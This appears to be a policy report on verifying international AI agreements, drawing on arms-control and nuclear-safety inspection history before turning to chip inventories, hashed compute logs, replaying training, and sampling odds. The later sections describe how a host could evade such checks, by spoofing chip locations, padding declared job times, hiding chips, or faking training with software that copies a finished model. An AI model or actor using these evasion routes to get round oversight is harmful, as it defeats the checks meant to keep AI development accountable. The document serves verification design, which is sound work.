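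Software could make the existing information more useful by comparing thousands of returns with scientific papers, purchases and earlier answers, which hardly any government does now. But it would have little data on the 35 countries that had never filed a form, and a well-hidden laboratory might leave no public trace. If the software did flag a laboratory, someone would still need the right to enter the building. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* likewise concludes that AI cannot supply a verification regime that the members have not agreed to.

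Members would also have to trust the software. A rival might suspect that an American system was trained to overlook American laboratories or to collect other countries' secrets. A large AI model would be much harder to examine than the simple warhead detectors that both sides could take apart.

The Working Group has made slow progress. In December 2025 it failed to finish its report, and the annual meeting of members that followed opened and closed in one day because Russia objected to the procedure. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the report's text, at least informally. They were less close to a final agreement than 93.5% would normally mean, because they can withdraw their agreement to any part if they do not accept the whole.

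The text also does not create an inspection system. Under it, the next review conference, due in 2027, would set up another group to discuss compliance and verification. In February the United States wanted to limit that group to the bans on acquiring and keeping biological weapons, while many other delegations wanted a wider scope. In August American delegates questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, less than a year after their president had promised to enforce the treaty. Iran and Russia objected to other parts of the report.

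Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process risked "imploding" without an agreement. The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that day that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

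## Have rivals ever checked that a technology was safe?

Rivals have seldom examined each other's technology for the risk of an accident. A chemical weapons inspector at a pesticide plant, for example, checks what the plant makes, not whether its tanks might leak. But American and Soviet engineers examined the safety of two spacecraft that docked in 1975, and reactor operators from East and West have reviewed the safety of each other's nuclear power plants since Chernobyl. IAEA staff have also monitored a nuclear plant on the front line in Ukraine since 2022. These cases are the closest precedents for checking an alignment claim.

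### Apollo and Soyuz

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to dock an American Apollo spacecraft with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit. Each crew would visit the other's ship, so a leak or fire in the Soyuz could kill Americans. Eleven months earlier, three cosmonauts had died while returning to Earth in Soyuz 11.

Five joint working groups prepared the flight, covering mission planning, guidance for docking, the docking hardware, radio, and life support. By early 1975, about 125 documents set out how the two countries' equipment would fit together, according to the *Annual Report to the NASA Administrator* (1975) by the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent group that advised NASA, the American space agency. Each country built its own docking mechanism. The Americans used motor-driven cables and the Soviets motor-driven screws, but the parts that touched had to match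 agreed dimensions.

The docking mechanism was almost the only Soviet flight hardware that American engineers could examine closely. They tested it together with their own in six major trials lasting more than 33 weeks in total, according to Apollo Explorer's online copy of NASA's official history, *The Partnership*. In Houston a simulator pushed the two mechanisms together at awkward angles and at temperatures from −40°C to 70°C. The Soviet unit behaved oddly in the cold because someone had left anti-rust grease inside it. In November 1974 the Americans found that one of their own alignment pins might jam. They told Moscow by telex and replaced the pins there within weeks.

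For the rest of the Soyuz, NASA depended mainly on what Soviet engineers told it. Each country wrote safety reports on its own ship, covering hazards such as fire and loss of pressure. NASA's engineers then listed events that could harm an astronaut, worked backwards to the possible causes, and asked for any data they lacked. One worry was that Apollo's radio might set off the explosive charges on the Soyuz. Soviet tests indicated that the charges would not fire even if the radio signal were 100 to 1,000 times as powerful.

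The Apollo-Soyuz flight plan reduced how much NASA had to take on trust. Apollo would steer while the two ships were joined, and could detach without Soviet help. The cosmonauts would breathe the air in the Soyuz for 52 hours before any American did.

### What the Soviets disclosed

NASA wanted to know exactly what had gone wrong on Soyuz 11. Glynn Lunney, the American technical director, asked his Soviet counterpart, Konstantin Bushuyev, several times in 1973. Bushuyev stalled and suggested that, in return, the Soviets should receive reports on Apollo's failures. The Americans showed him a message proving that Moscow already had the report on Apollo 13.

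Bushuyev gave a full account that October, apparently after having to persuade many people at home. Explosive charges meant to fire in sequence had fired all at once. The shock opened a valve at an altitude of 168 kilometres, and the loss of air killed the crew within about 30 seconds. Specialists in Houston found his account consistent with the flight data, according to Apollo Explorer. But the data also came from Moscow, so the comparison could show that the explanation made physical sense but not that the data were genuine.

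NASA had some independent evidence. In December 1974 Soyuz 16 rehearsed the Soviet half of the mission, and American stations tracked it. When a later Soyuz launch failed in April 1975, Bushuyev blamed a relay and said the rockets for the joint flight had a newer type. Apollo Explorer records that rockets with the newer relay had already flown ten times.

Soviet officials were less candid about spacecraft the Americans would not board. Salyut 2 was a military space station meant for a crew, and American tracking stations reported that it broke into many pieces in April 1973. At talks that October, Boris Petrov, who led the Soviet side, said it had been an automatic test and that nobody had planned to send a crew. He also said that Cosmos 557, another failed craft, had nothing to do with human spaceflight, although it was a civilian station meant for a crew.

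Declassified papers described in The Space Review's *Handshakes and histories* (2020) show that the Soviet government protected its secrets by creating a separate control centre that foreigners could visit and by taking the engineers who met Americans off military work. The KGB supervised the arrangements. These precautions resemble managed access, although the Soviets applied them to people and buildings as well as equipment.

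The safety panel had no first-hand data on the Soyuz, so it relied on the working groups' judgement and the spacecraft's flight record. Four panel members met Bushuyev in February 1975. Russian has one word for both "safety" and "security", so an interpreter assured him beforehand that they did not work for American intelligence. The panel concluded that the joint phase would be about as safe as earlier American flights in Earth orbit.

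The ships docked successfully that July. One safe flight is weak evidence that the panel was right, because a Soyuz with a 5% chance of a fatal accident would still avoid one 19 times out of 20. The most serious accident happened during Apollo's descent, when poisonous fumes from its own thrusters entered the cabin, and all three astronauts went to hospital.

### Reactor reviews after Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread fallout across Europe. One cause was a design flaw. Inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody had fixed it or properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. In August 1986, Soviet experts gave the IAEA a detailed account that mainly blamed the operators. The agency's advisers largely accepted this account, but in 1992 they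 put much more weight on the design. As with Soyuz 11, outsiders could check the explanation only against the information they had.

Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. They represented 150 authorities running plants in 31 countries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). WANO copied many of its programmes from an American industry body created after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. A WANO team carried out the first peer review in 1992, at the Soviet-designed Paks plant in Hungary. By 2003 WANO had completed 200, according to its magazine (WANO, 2003).

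In a peer review, staff from other companies' plants spend two or three weeks watching people operate and maintain the reactor. They compare what they see with WANO's written performance objectives and give the managers a confidential list of strengths and weaknesses. A team later returns to check on progress. World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* stresses that the method depends on discretion and trust. A manager who expects the findings to stay private has less reason to hide a problem, but the public cannot learn whether the plant corrected it.

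Since the early 1980s, the IAEA has run similar reviews, called operational safety missions, at the invitation of host governments. In 1988 a team visited the Rovno plant in Soviet Ukraine.

Governments review one another's nuclear safety under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they adopted in June 1994. Each writes a report, usually every three years, on how it meets the convention's obligations. The others read it, send written questions and discuss the answers in groups. The process doesn't include plant inspections, and in a summary published by the IAEA, the members acknowledged that it depends on the accuracy and completeness of what each country reports.

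| | WANO peer review | IAEA operational safety mission | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews** | Staff from other operators | International experts chosen by the IAEA | Other member governments |
| **What they examine** | Work at the plant | Work at the plant | The government's own report |
| **Standard** | WANO's performance objectives | IAEA safety standards | The convention's articles, based largely on IAEA principles from 1993 |
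| **What the public sees** | Normally nothing | Most reports, unless the host objects | National reports, but not the debates |
| **After a bad finding** | A follow-up visit and pressure from other operators | A follow-up visit, usually within two years | More questions at the next meeting |

The convention sets no penalties. If a government cannot make an old reactor safe enough, it should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, but the government itself decides when that is, taking the social and economic effects into account.

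### Did the reviews change anything?

In 1991 IAEA experts found four old Soviet-designed reactors at Kozloduy, Bulgaria, in very poor condition and warned against running them without repairs. In response, Bulgaria took reactors out of service for work, with help from Western governments and WANO. But it closed the four reactors permanently only between 2002 and 2006, as a condition of joining the European Union.

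The IAEA reports that plants have usually dealt with most of its recommendations, or made good progress on them, by the time a team returns. This is evidence that plants changed their practices, though the agency is assessing its own programme and the plants had asked for the reviews.

Evidence about the convention is thinner. Members sent one another three times as many questions at the 2002 meeting as at the first one in 1999, according to the IAEA (2002). The increase shows that governments took the exercise more seriously, but it doesn't show that reactors became safer. GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, a 2010 study by the US Congress's audit office, found that members particularly valued the duties to write reports and to have strong, independent regulators. Some also complained that the reports contained no measures of performance, which made progress hard to judge. Another complaint concerned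 public access to the reports. The United States had published its 2001 report and its answers to questions, but the full set of national reports became public only in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* (2017).

The Fukushima accident exposed a gap in all three kinds of review. In March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, whose operator had prepared for waves of about six metres. The operator's staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. WANO's reviewers concentrated on how people ran a plant rather than on whether its designers had planned for the right worst case. Japan's reports under the convention had also gone through several rounds of questions.

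In 2007, an IAEA team examined Japan's nuclear regulator and recommended clarifying its role. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it stayed there until after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The team had identified part of the problem but could not make the government act on it.

WANO then decided to review every plant at least once every four years instead of six, and to include preparations for severe accidents in its reviews. Switzerland proposed amending the convention so that owners would have to bring old reactors closer to the safety standards for new ones. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the members instead adopted a declaration that was not legally binding.

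### Monitors at Zaporizhzhia

In March 2022, Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest nuclear power station. Ukrainian staff kept working there under Russian control. An IAEA team crossed the front line on 1 September, and the agency has since kept a few experts at the plant, replacing them in rotation. They mainly watch for anything that could cause an accident, whereas safeguards inspectors look for missing nuclear material.

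Their standard is a list of seven requirements that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, set out days after the invasion. These include intact buildings, working safety equipment, staff free from undue pressure, and reliable power from outside the site. The agency publishes frequent updates, so its findings are much more public than those of a WANO review.

The monitors' access has depended on the Russian occupiers. In early July 2023 Ukraine said that objects resembling explosives had appeared on the roofs of two reactor buildings. The monitors could not inspect both roofs until 3 August. They found no explosives, but they could not tell what had been there a month earlier. They did see mines between the plant's inner and outer fences. In April 2024 they confirmed that drones had struck the site, but the agency did not say who had sent them.

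The IAEA has been more useful as a go-between. In September 2025 the plant lost all outside power and had to run its cooling pumps on diesel generators for a month. The agency arranged local ceasefires with both sides so that crews could repair the power lines. All six reactors were already shut down, which left more time to prevent their fuel from overheating.

### Shared danger, standards and military secrets

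In each case, an accident would have hurt both sides. The two crews shared a sealed space, fallout crosses borders, and WANO's *Our history* says Chernobyl ended the belief that operators could work in isolation. But shared danger was not enough by itself. Fallout could cross borders before 1986 too, yet operators founded WANO only after Chernobyl's did. Russia and Ukraine both had reasons to fear a release of radiation at Zaporizhzhia, and they admitted monitors but did not agree to stop fighting around the plant.

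Agreed engineering standards also helped, but rivals could create some of them as they went. Soviet designers were responsible for the safety of their own work and proved it largely in test flights, while NASA had separate safety offices and relied more on ground simulations. The two sides agreed on dimensions, pressures and a list of hazards without settling which approach was better, and this took three years for a single mission. They could do it because both already understood how metal fails and how much oxygen a person needs. Alignment has no comparable standard. Reviewers can also share a standard that leaves out the decisive risk, as they did at Fukushima.

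Reviewers could usually call a reactor or spacecraft unsafe without weakening its owner's armed forces. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil power plants on land, not submarine reactors. The CIA expected neither the United States nor the Soviet Union to gain much technically from the Apollo-Soyuz flight, although American intelligence officers later measured a Soyuz on display in a Washington museum. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant is an exception, because a report on damage or explosives there may also reveal what soldiers are doing. Inspectors have continued to monitor the plant, but they have faced delays and been kept out of some areas.

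A bad finding can still be very expensive, as it was for Bulgaria. WANO keeps its reports confidential, which makes operators more willing to show colleagues their problems, but a government could not use a secret report to convince a suspicious rival that its plant was safe.

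## Which verification designs survived rivalry?

A treaty can stay in force after its inspections have lost most of their value. Open Skies still has 32 members, but they cannot fly over Russia. The table below therefore shows, for each arrangement, whether inspections still took place in 2026, whether rivals used them on each other, whether inspectors caught violations, and whether a finding had consequences.

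| Arrangement | Still taking place? | Between rivals? | Caught violations? | Consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Yes | Yes | No military breach reported | Untested |
| Outer Space Treaty | Never began | No | No; American intelligence reported a suspected Russian weapon | Russia vetoed a UN resolution |
| Open Skies | Only among remaining members | Until Russia left in 2021 | Only breaches of the flight rules, as it set no limits on arms | Retaliation, then American withdrawal |
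| IAEA safeguards | Yes, but not at Iran's bombed sites | Through an agency | North Korea and Iran, but not Iraq before 1991 | UN sanctions on Iran; none on North Korea in the 1990s |
| Iran nuclear deal | No; extra monitoring ended in 2021 | Through the IAEA | Iran passed the limits after the American exit | None that restored the limits |
| Argentina and Brazil (ABACC) | Yes | Former rivals | None known | Untested |
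| INF Treaty | No; ended in 2001 | Yes | No major one; intelligence agencies reported the later Russian missile | American withdrawal |
| START I and New START | No; stopped in 2020 | Yes | No major one | Washington withheld data after Russia barred inspectors |
| Nuclear test limits | No; both countries stopped testing | Yes, briefly | None confirmed | Untested |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, but no challenge inspection ever | Through an agency | Syria | Syria lost its voting rights |
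| Biological Weapons Convention | Never began | Only informal visits, 1991–94 | No; defectors exposed the Soviet programme | Western pressure, then a Russian admission |
| Apollo-Soyuz safety checks | No; ended with the 1975 flight | Yes | Faults, not violations | Engineers replaced parts |
| Reactor safety reviews | Yes | Operators from East and West | Unsafe Bulgarian reactors, but not the danger at Fukushima | Repairs and, much later, closures |
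| Zaporizhzhia monitors | Yes | Through an agency | Mines and drone strikes | Local ceasefires for repairs |

Among the arms agreements, only IAEA safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention meet all four tests, and each meets them only partly. International agencies run both. The Antarctic Treaty meets the first two tests, but nobody knows how governments would respond if an inspector found a weapon there.

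The third test is the hardest to interpret. If inspectors found no violation, they may have deterred cheating or failed to notice it. There is good evidence that Russia complied with the treaties on long-range missiles for many years. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, accuses Moscow of breaking several other agreements but reports that it consistently kept to START I and New START. Christopher Ford was then a senior American arms control official and had no obvious reason to overstate Russia's compliance.

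### Scoring the treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. More than 20 teams spent two days analysing it in April 2026, according to the centre's *AMC Data* page. Their results are therefore preliminary.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. They gave the most weight, 2.0 each, to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access. Automatic inspections and the number of stages in a weapon's life that inspectors can check had weights of 1.5 each. The independence of the inspectors and any provisions for satellites and other national technical means had lower weights.

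| Agreement | Score | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired on schedule in 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | Inspections stopped in 2020; treaty expired on schedule in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Inspections ended on schedule in 2001; treaty collapsed in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | Collapsed after the United States left in 2018 |
| Open Skies | 36.47 | In force without the United States and Russia |
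| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force, without inspections |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force, with inspections |

Wan and colleagues used unequal weights because they thought equal ones would overvalue features that do not directly check weapons. That judgement is reasonable, but it affects the ranking. Suppose treaty A scores 20 points more than treaty B on depth of access, while B scores 30 points more on independent inspectors. A leads by 40 to 30 if access counts twice as much as independence, but B leads by 30 to 20 if they count equally. An online version of the score lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

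A more basic problem, which no choice of weights would fix, is that the score describes what a treaty's text provides for. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, yet it scores slightly higher than the Antarctic Treaty, whose inspectors may enter any station at any time. The Antarctic Treaty probably scores low because it grants one broad right instead of setting out many separate procedures. START I's inspection protocol, by contrast, ran to 74 pages (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*).

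### Why did the most intensive treaties end?

The four agreements with the highest scores have all ended, while the Antarctic Treaty still works. Some of those endings were planned, so this pattern is weaker evidence against intensive inspection than it first appears. START I ran its full term, and New START replaced it. The INF inspections stopped ten years after the two countries had destroyed their declared missiles. Only Russia, under New START, and Iran, under the 2015 deal, withdrew access that other parties still wanted.

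Higher stakes could explain part of the pattern, because governments may design the most intensive checks for the weapons that matter most to them and then be most tempted to abandon those agreements. Wan and colleagues found that agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that whether states want to limit a weapon depends mainly on its military value.

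*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, a study of 22 agreements since the First World War, supports the second half of this argument. It rated each agreement's success from 0 to 1, based mainly on how long it lasted and whether its members went to war. Agreements did badly when rival great powers limited their total forces without giving authority to an outside body. The INF Treaty got 0.6, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe got 0.4, and two sets of naval agreements from the 1930s got 0. Four agreements that demilitarised particular places, including Norway's Svalbard islands and Finland's Åland islands, all got 1.

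These places have much in common with Antarctica. A government that gives up bases on a remote island keeps the rest of its forces, whereas a limit on total forces reflects a military balance that later shifts. The limits in the 1990 European treaty were based on two alliances of similar strength, but one dissolved the next year and several of its members later joined the other.

A second explanation is that agreements with intensive inspections usually depend on two governments, so the inspections end if either one leaves. The Iran deal had seven parties, but it depended on American sanctions relief and Iranian restraint. A larger treaty can continue without a member, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did after North Korea left, although inspectors then lose access to the country that worries the other members most.

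Russian statements about New START fit this explanation. TIME quotes the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as saying a return to dialogue was "simply impossible" unless Washington changed its hostile policy towards Russia. He objected to American policy, including support for Ukraine, rather than the conduct of inspectors. *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation*, published on the Australian defence website The Strategist, argues more generally that arms control broke down because states chose to leave, not because the system stopped working. That is true of the Iran deal but too simple for the INF Treaty, which the United States left after alleging a violation that inspectors no longer had any right to investigate.

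A third explanation is that intrusive verification itself causes disputes. Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), examined 29 agreements that had entered into force. Seventeen had no verification, and these were more likely to last over 24 years. Budlong does not claim that the lack of verification made them last longer. The sample includes groups that only coordinate export controls, and the analysis does not adjust for treaties with a planned end date. Most of the verified agreements were between Washington and Moscow, so the result could equally reflect those agreements' dependence on two governments.

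*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), by another of the Uppsala teams, found no sign that strict verification discourages governments from joining treaties. It compared the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty with the share of signatories that had not ratified it. That share was slightly smaller in treaties with more verification, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The comparison leaves out governments that may never sign because they strongly dislike inspection, and it doesn't show whether those that join a treaty stay in it.

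The missile treaties give little support to the idea that intrusiveness made inspection fragile. START I involved hundreds of inspections in its first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Wasil and colleagues record that diplomats and the treaty's joint commission settled the disputes that arose. The dispute that ended the INF Treaty began after its inspections had ended. Open Skies is better evidence for the idea, because its members did quarrel over the flights themselves. Together, the cases suggest that intensive inspection was fragile mainly because it depended on two governments, and that high stakes gave those governments reasons to leave.

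### Routine visits and accusations

Routine inspections have the best record between hostile states. A government can let inspectors into a polar station or chemical plant without conceding that it is under suspicion. By contrast, no government has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and North Korea refused the IAEA's demand for a special inspection in 1993.

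Routine visits mostly cover declared sites, however, so a system also needs a right to look elsewhere, as Iraq's secret programme showed.

### A rival's inspectors or an agency's

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined who carried out each of the 99 verification mechanisms in their database of 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other under 95% of the mechanisms. In treaties with more parties, an international institution supplied the inspectors for 47%. Hundreds of governments would struggle to organise visits to one another, and findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

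*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) analysed the same mechanisms but counted 31 agreements instead of 33. Agencies tended to have access to wider areas, while rivals had closer access to particular items, such as a missile. Agencies also held nine of the 13 powers to investigate a suspected violation, although they ran only 21% of all the mechanisms. These are formal powers, and some have never been used.

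Inspectors from an international agency have sometimes kept access that a rival state's inspectors could hardly have obtained. Iran let the IAEA visit its Bushehr power station in 2026, months after American attacks. A rival's accusations are also easier to dispute than an agency's findings. *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticised Washington's 2020 findings on other countries for offering little evidence. But agency findings do not guarantee agreement. When the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, Russia and China voted against.

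Inspections by the rival state's own inspectors worked well for Washington and Moscow, which had similar arsenals and could demand equal access. Wan and colleagues credit this symmetry for the high scores of the two countries' treaties. Britain, the United States and Russia lacked this symmetry when they visited one another's biological sites in the 1990s, and they could not agree on equal access.

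### Shared data and limits on what inspectors see

Declarations are most useful when somebody can check them on site. Inspectors could compare a missile's number with New START's database, and laboratory samples exposed North Korea's false account of its plutonium. Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention have had much less effect because few governments read them and nobody may visit a laboratory to check them. States can also easily stop sharing data, as Washington and Moscow did with most of their New START data soon after the inspections collapsed.

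Agencies can use cameras, seals and sensors to keep collecting information between visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by a rival.

Limits on what inspectors could see made several of these arrangements possible. Shrouds hid the shape of American and Russian warheads, and panels hid Brazil's centrifuges, but inspectors could still check what they needed to. Such limits help only when inspectors can get the evidence without seeing the secret. After drones attacked Russian bomber bases, Putin objected to letting Americans onto the bases at all, and shrouds could not have resolved that objection.

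### Settling disputes

The INF Treaty's joint commission could not resolve the two sides' accusations. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should raise concerns early and in confidence, because positions become fixed once accusations are public. According to Ford, Russia began flight-testing the disputed missile in 2008, but the United States did not raise it with Russia until May 2013. It made the charge public in 2014. An earlier approach might still have failed, because Russia had, by Ford's account, openly wanted to end or change the treaty since at least 2004.

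Pressure worked better when Moscow wanted something in return. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Washington warned that it would make no new agreement on long-range missiles until Moscow corrected the violation. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, eventually admitted "a clear violation", and by 1991 the Soviets had begun dismantling the radar. The treaty had no on-site inspections, so the United States achieved this through satellites and bargaining power.

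The IAEA's board and the OPCW can overrule an accused member by majority vote. Two rivals cannot do this because neither can outvote the other, so they would need an outside arbiter or a penalty agreed in advance.

Accused states also need a fair way to defend themselves, particularly because false alarms are unavoidable. A government without one has more reason to obstruct the next inspection after a mistaken charge. *Who Watches the Watchers?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that, across 128 coded agreements from the Uppsala database, the power to contest a finding had not kept pace with the power to monitor.

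### Changing the rules after a failure

Permanent organisations have adapted best. The IAEA created the Additional Protocol after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, OPCW members gave their investigators the power to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria, and WANO reviewed nuclear plants more often after the Fukushima accident.

Agreements without a strong organisation usually needed new negotiations. The United States and Russia negotiated a replacement for START I, but they never restored inspections under the INF Treaty. Members of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe signed a revised version in 1999, but it never took effect. The biological weapons talks required consensus, so the United States was able to end work on an inspection protocol in 2001 by opposing it.

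### Deals that were never made

Governments sign few arms control agreements, and they tend to sign them when verification looks either possible or unnecessary. Successful inspections of missile bases are therefore weak evidence about how similar inspections would work for cyber weapons, where rivals have not accepted them. Databases also omit undetected cheating.

The cases are also not independent. Three of the four highest scores come from one relationship, in which START I drew on the INF Treaty and New START drew on START I. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of the 128 agreements studied had no oversight. It counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Because so many strong designs date from the same few years, it is hard to tell how much of their success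 came from good rules and how much from the end of the Cold War.

Even agreements with the same features can have opposite results. The study of European agreements recorded the same features for the 2008 ceasefire in Georgia and the later Minsk agreements on Ukraine. Both involved great powers, demilitarised an area and gave authority to an outside body, and neither limited national forces. The study rated Georgia's agreement a complete success and Minsk a complete failure.

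## Which facts about an AI model could a rival check?

A claim that an AI model is aligned is too broad for a rival to check all at once, but a rival might be able to check some of the narrower claims it depends on. The table lists these narrower claims from easiest to hardest to check.

| Question | Example of a claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute exists, and where? | We have 100,000 advanced chips at four sites | Chip inventories, inspections, satellite images |
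| What did it run? | These chips trained one model on this data | Network records, repeated calculations, power readings |
| Which model came out, and is it the one in use? | Model A, and no other, answers our users | Digital fingerprints, signed records from chips |
| How did it behave on agreed tests? | Model A refused all 500 requests for help with a weapon | Tests inside a secure facility |
| How will it behave in untested situations? | Model A will keep within its limits | No direct measurement |

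Several properties of AI help with the first four questions. A data centre that can train a leading model uses a great deal of electricity and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors can repeat a computation to see whether they get the same result, whereas they cannot repeat a nuclear test to check its yield. A model is a computer file, so two governments can confirm that they are talking about exactly the same one.

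### Counting the chips

A chip inventory would work much like a missile declaration. Each state would list its chips and their locations. Inspectors would then count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say governments could start this immediately if they allowed access to their data centres.

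*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites. The paper also notes that a state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underground or underwater.

Ideally, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory until it is destroyed. That is realistic for new chips, but many are already in use. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading maker, shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023. Any existing chips that inspectors failed to trace could form a hidden stock.

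Future chips might report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and a fast enough reply would prove that it was nearby, since no signal travels faster than light. The chip would identify itself with a secret key. A state that extracted the key could use another device to make the chip seem to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to need better chip security.

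An inventory also becomes less useful over time. As chips and training methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability, so a hidden stock that is harmless today may matter in a few years. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could hold back a particular capability forever, but they expect it to give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences.

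### Recording what the chips did

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors at laboratories and data centres to question staff and examine equipment. This would need little new technology, but inspectors cannot see what chips are calculating by looking at them. If a government were helping its companies to cheat, a rival would also want evidence from the machines.

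Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes one way to collect that evidence. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes in and out of a group of chips and calculate a short code, called a *hash*, from it. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The rival receives only the hashes, while the host keeps the data and a list of what each part was for.

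Later, the rival picks some hashes at random. The host must load the matching data onto computers in a sealed room inside its own data centre. These computers check that the data gives the same hash, then repeat the calculation. Only a short verdict leaves the room. The host cannot alter the data after hashing it, because the hash would no longer match, and it does not know in advance which records the rival will choose.

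Each side would suspect the other's equipment, as with the detectors that scientists designed for warheads. Cankaya addresses this with glass splitters that copy the light in a fibre-optic cable. The splitters contain no electronics, so both sides can inspect them under a microscope. They also let the host see everything the rival's tap sends out and recalculate the hashes itself.

To check training, inspectors would start from a copy of the model that the host saved partway through, repeat the next stretch of training on the declared data, and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, which may prevent a match. In a test that covered answering requests but not training, Cankaya reports reproducing a small language model's calculations exactly, using a record of details such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests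 the chip handled together.

Inspectors must also check that the recorded jobs account for all the chips' time. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify jobs that used 71 million, the missing million would be enough to run almost 1,400 chips in secret all month.

A host could hide such work by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. For example, it could use efficient software to finish a job in 30 days, report that the job took 60, and use the chips for something else during the other 30. If inspectors assumed that all software is efficient, they would suspect honest developers whose software is slow. Power meters would help only partly, because a chip's power use has no simple relationship to the number of calculations it performs.

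### How much of this works today?

Engineers are still designing and testing the verification equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo was building a pilot to record and repeat the work of one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway to hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre, but they have not built it.

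One unsolved problem is how to stop a host from secretly training a model on chips it declared for answering users' requests. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that inspectors would need to do at least one of three things: account for more than 95% of the chips' computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or check outputs so closely that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data. Its author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of these.

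Researchers differ on how much work verification still needs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could check some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would need major investment. Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of methods need years of development, but they also think closer physical access could often make up for missing technology. Rivals may refuse that access, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), by Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, also calls for more testing involving governments and industry.

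### Three hundred checks

Repeating every calculation would take about as much computing as the original work, so inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose that 1% of the logged segments are false. Each segment that inspectors pick has a 99% chance of being genuine, and the chance that 300 are all genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore:

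1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If 1% of a log's segments are false, inspectors need about 300 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one, whether the log has a hundred thousand segments or a billion. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks would find one just 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. Sampling limits only the share of the log that could be false, so a large data centre could still hide a lot of work. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% is the work of 1,000 chips.

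The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every false segment they check. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching the host falls to about 78%. They could miss a false segment if, for example, the host wrote "training" software that copies a finished model hidden in the data. Inspectors who repeated that step would get exactly the recorded result, although the declared training never happened.

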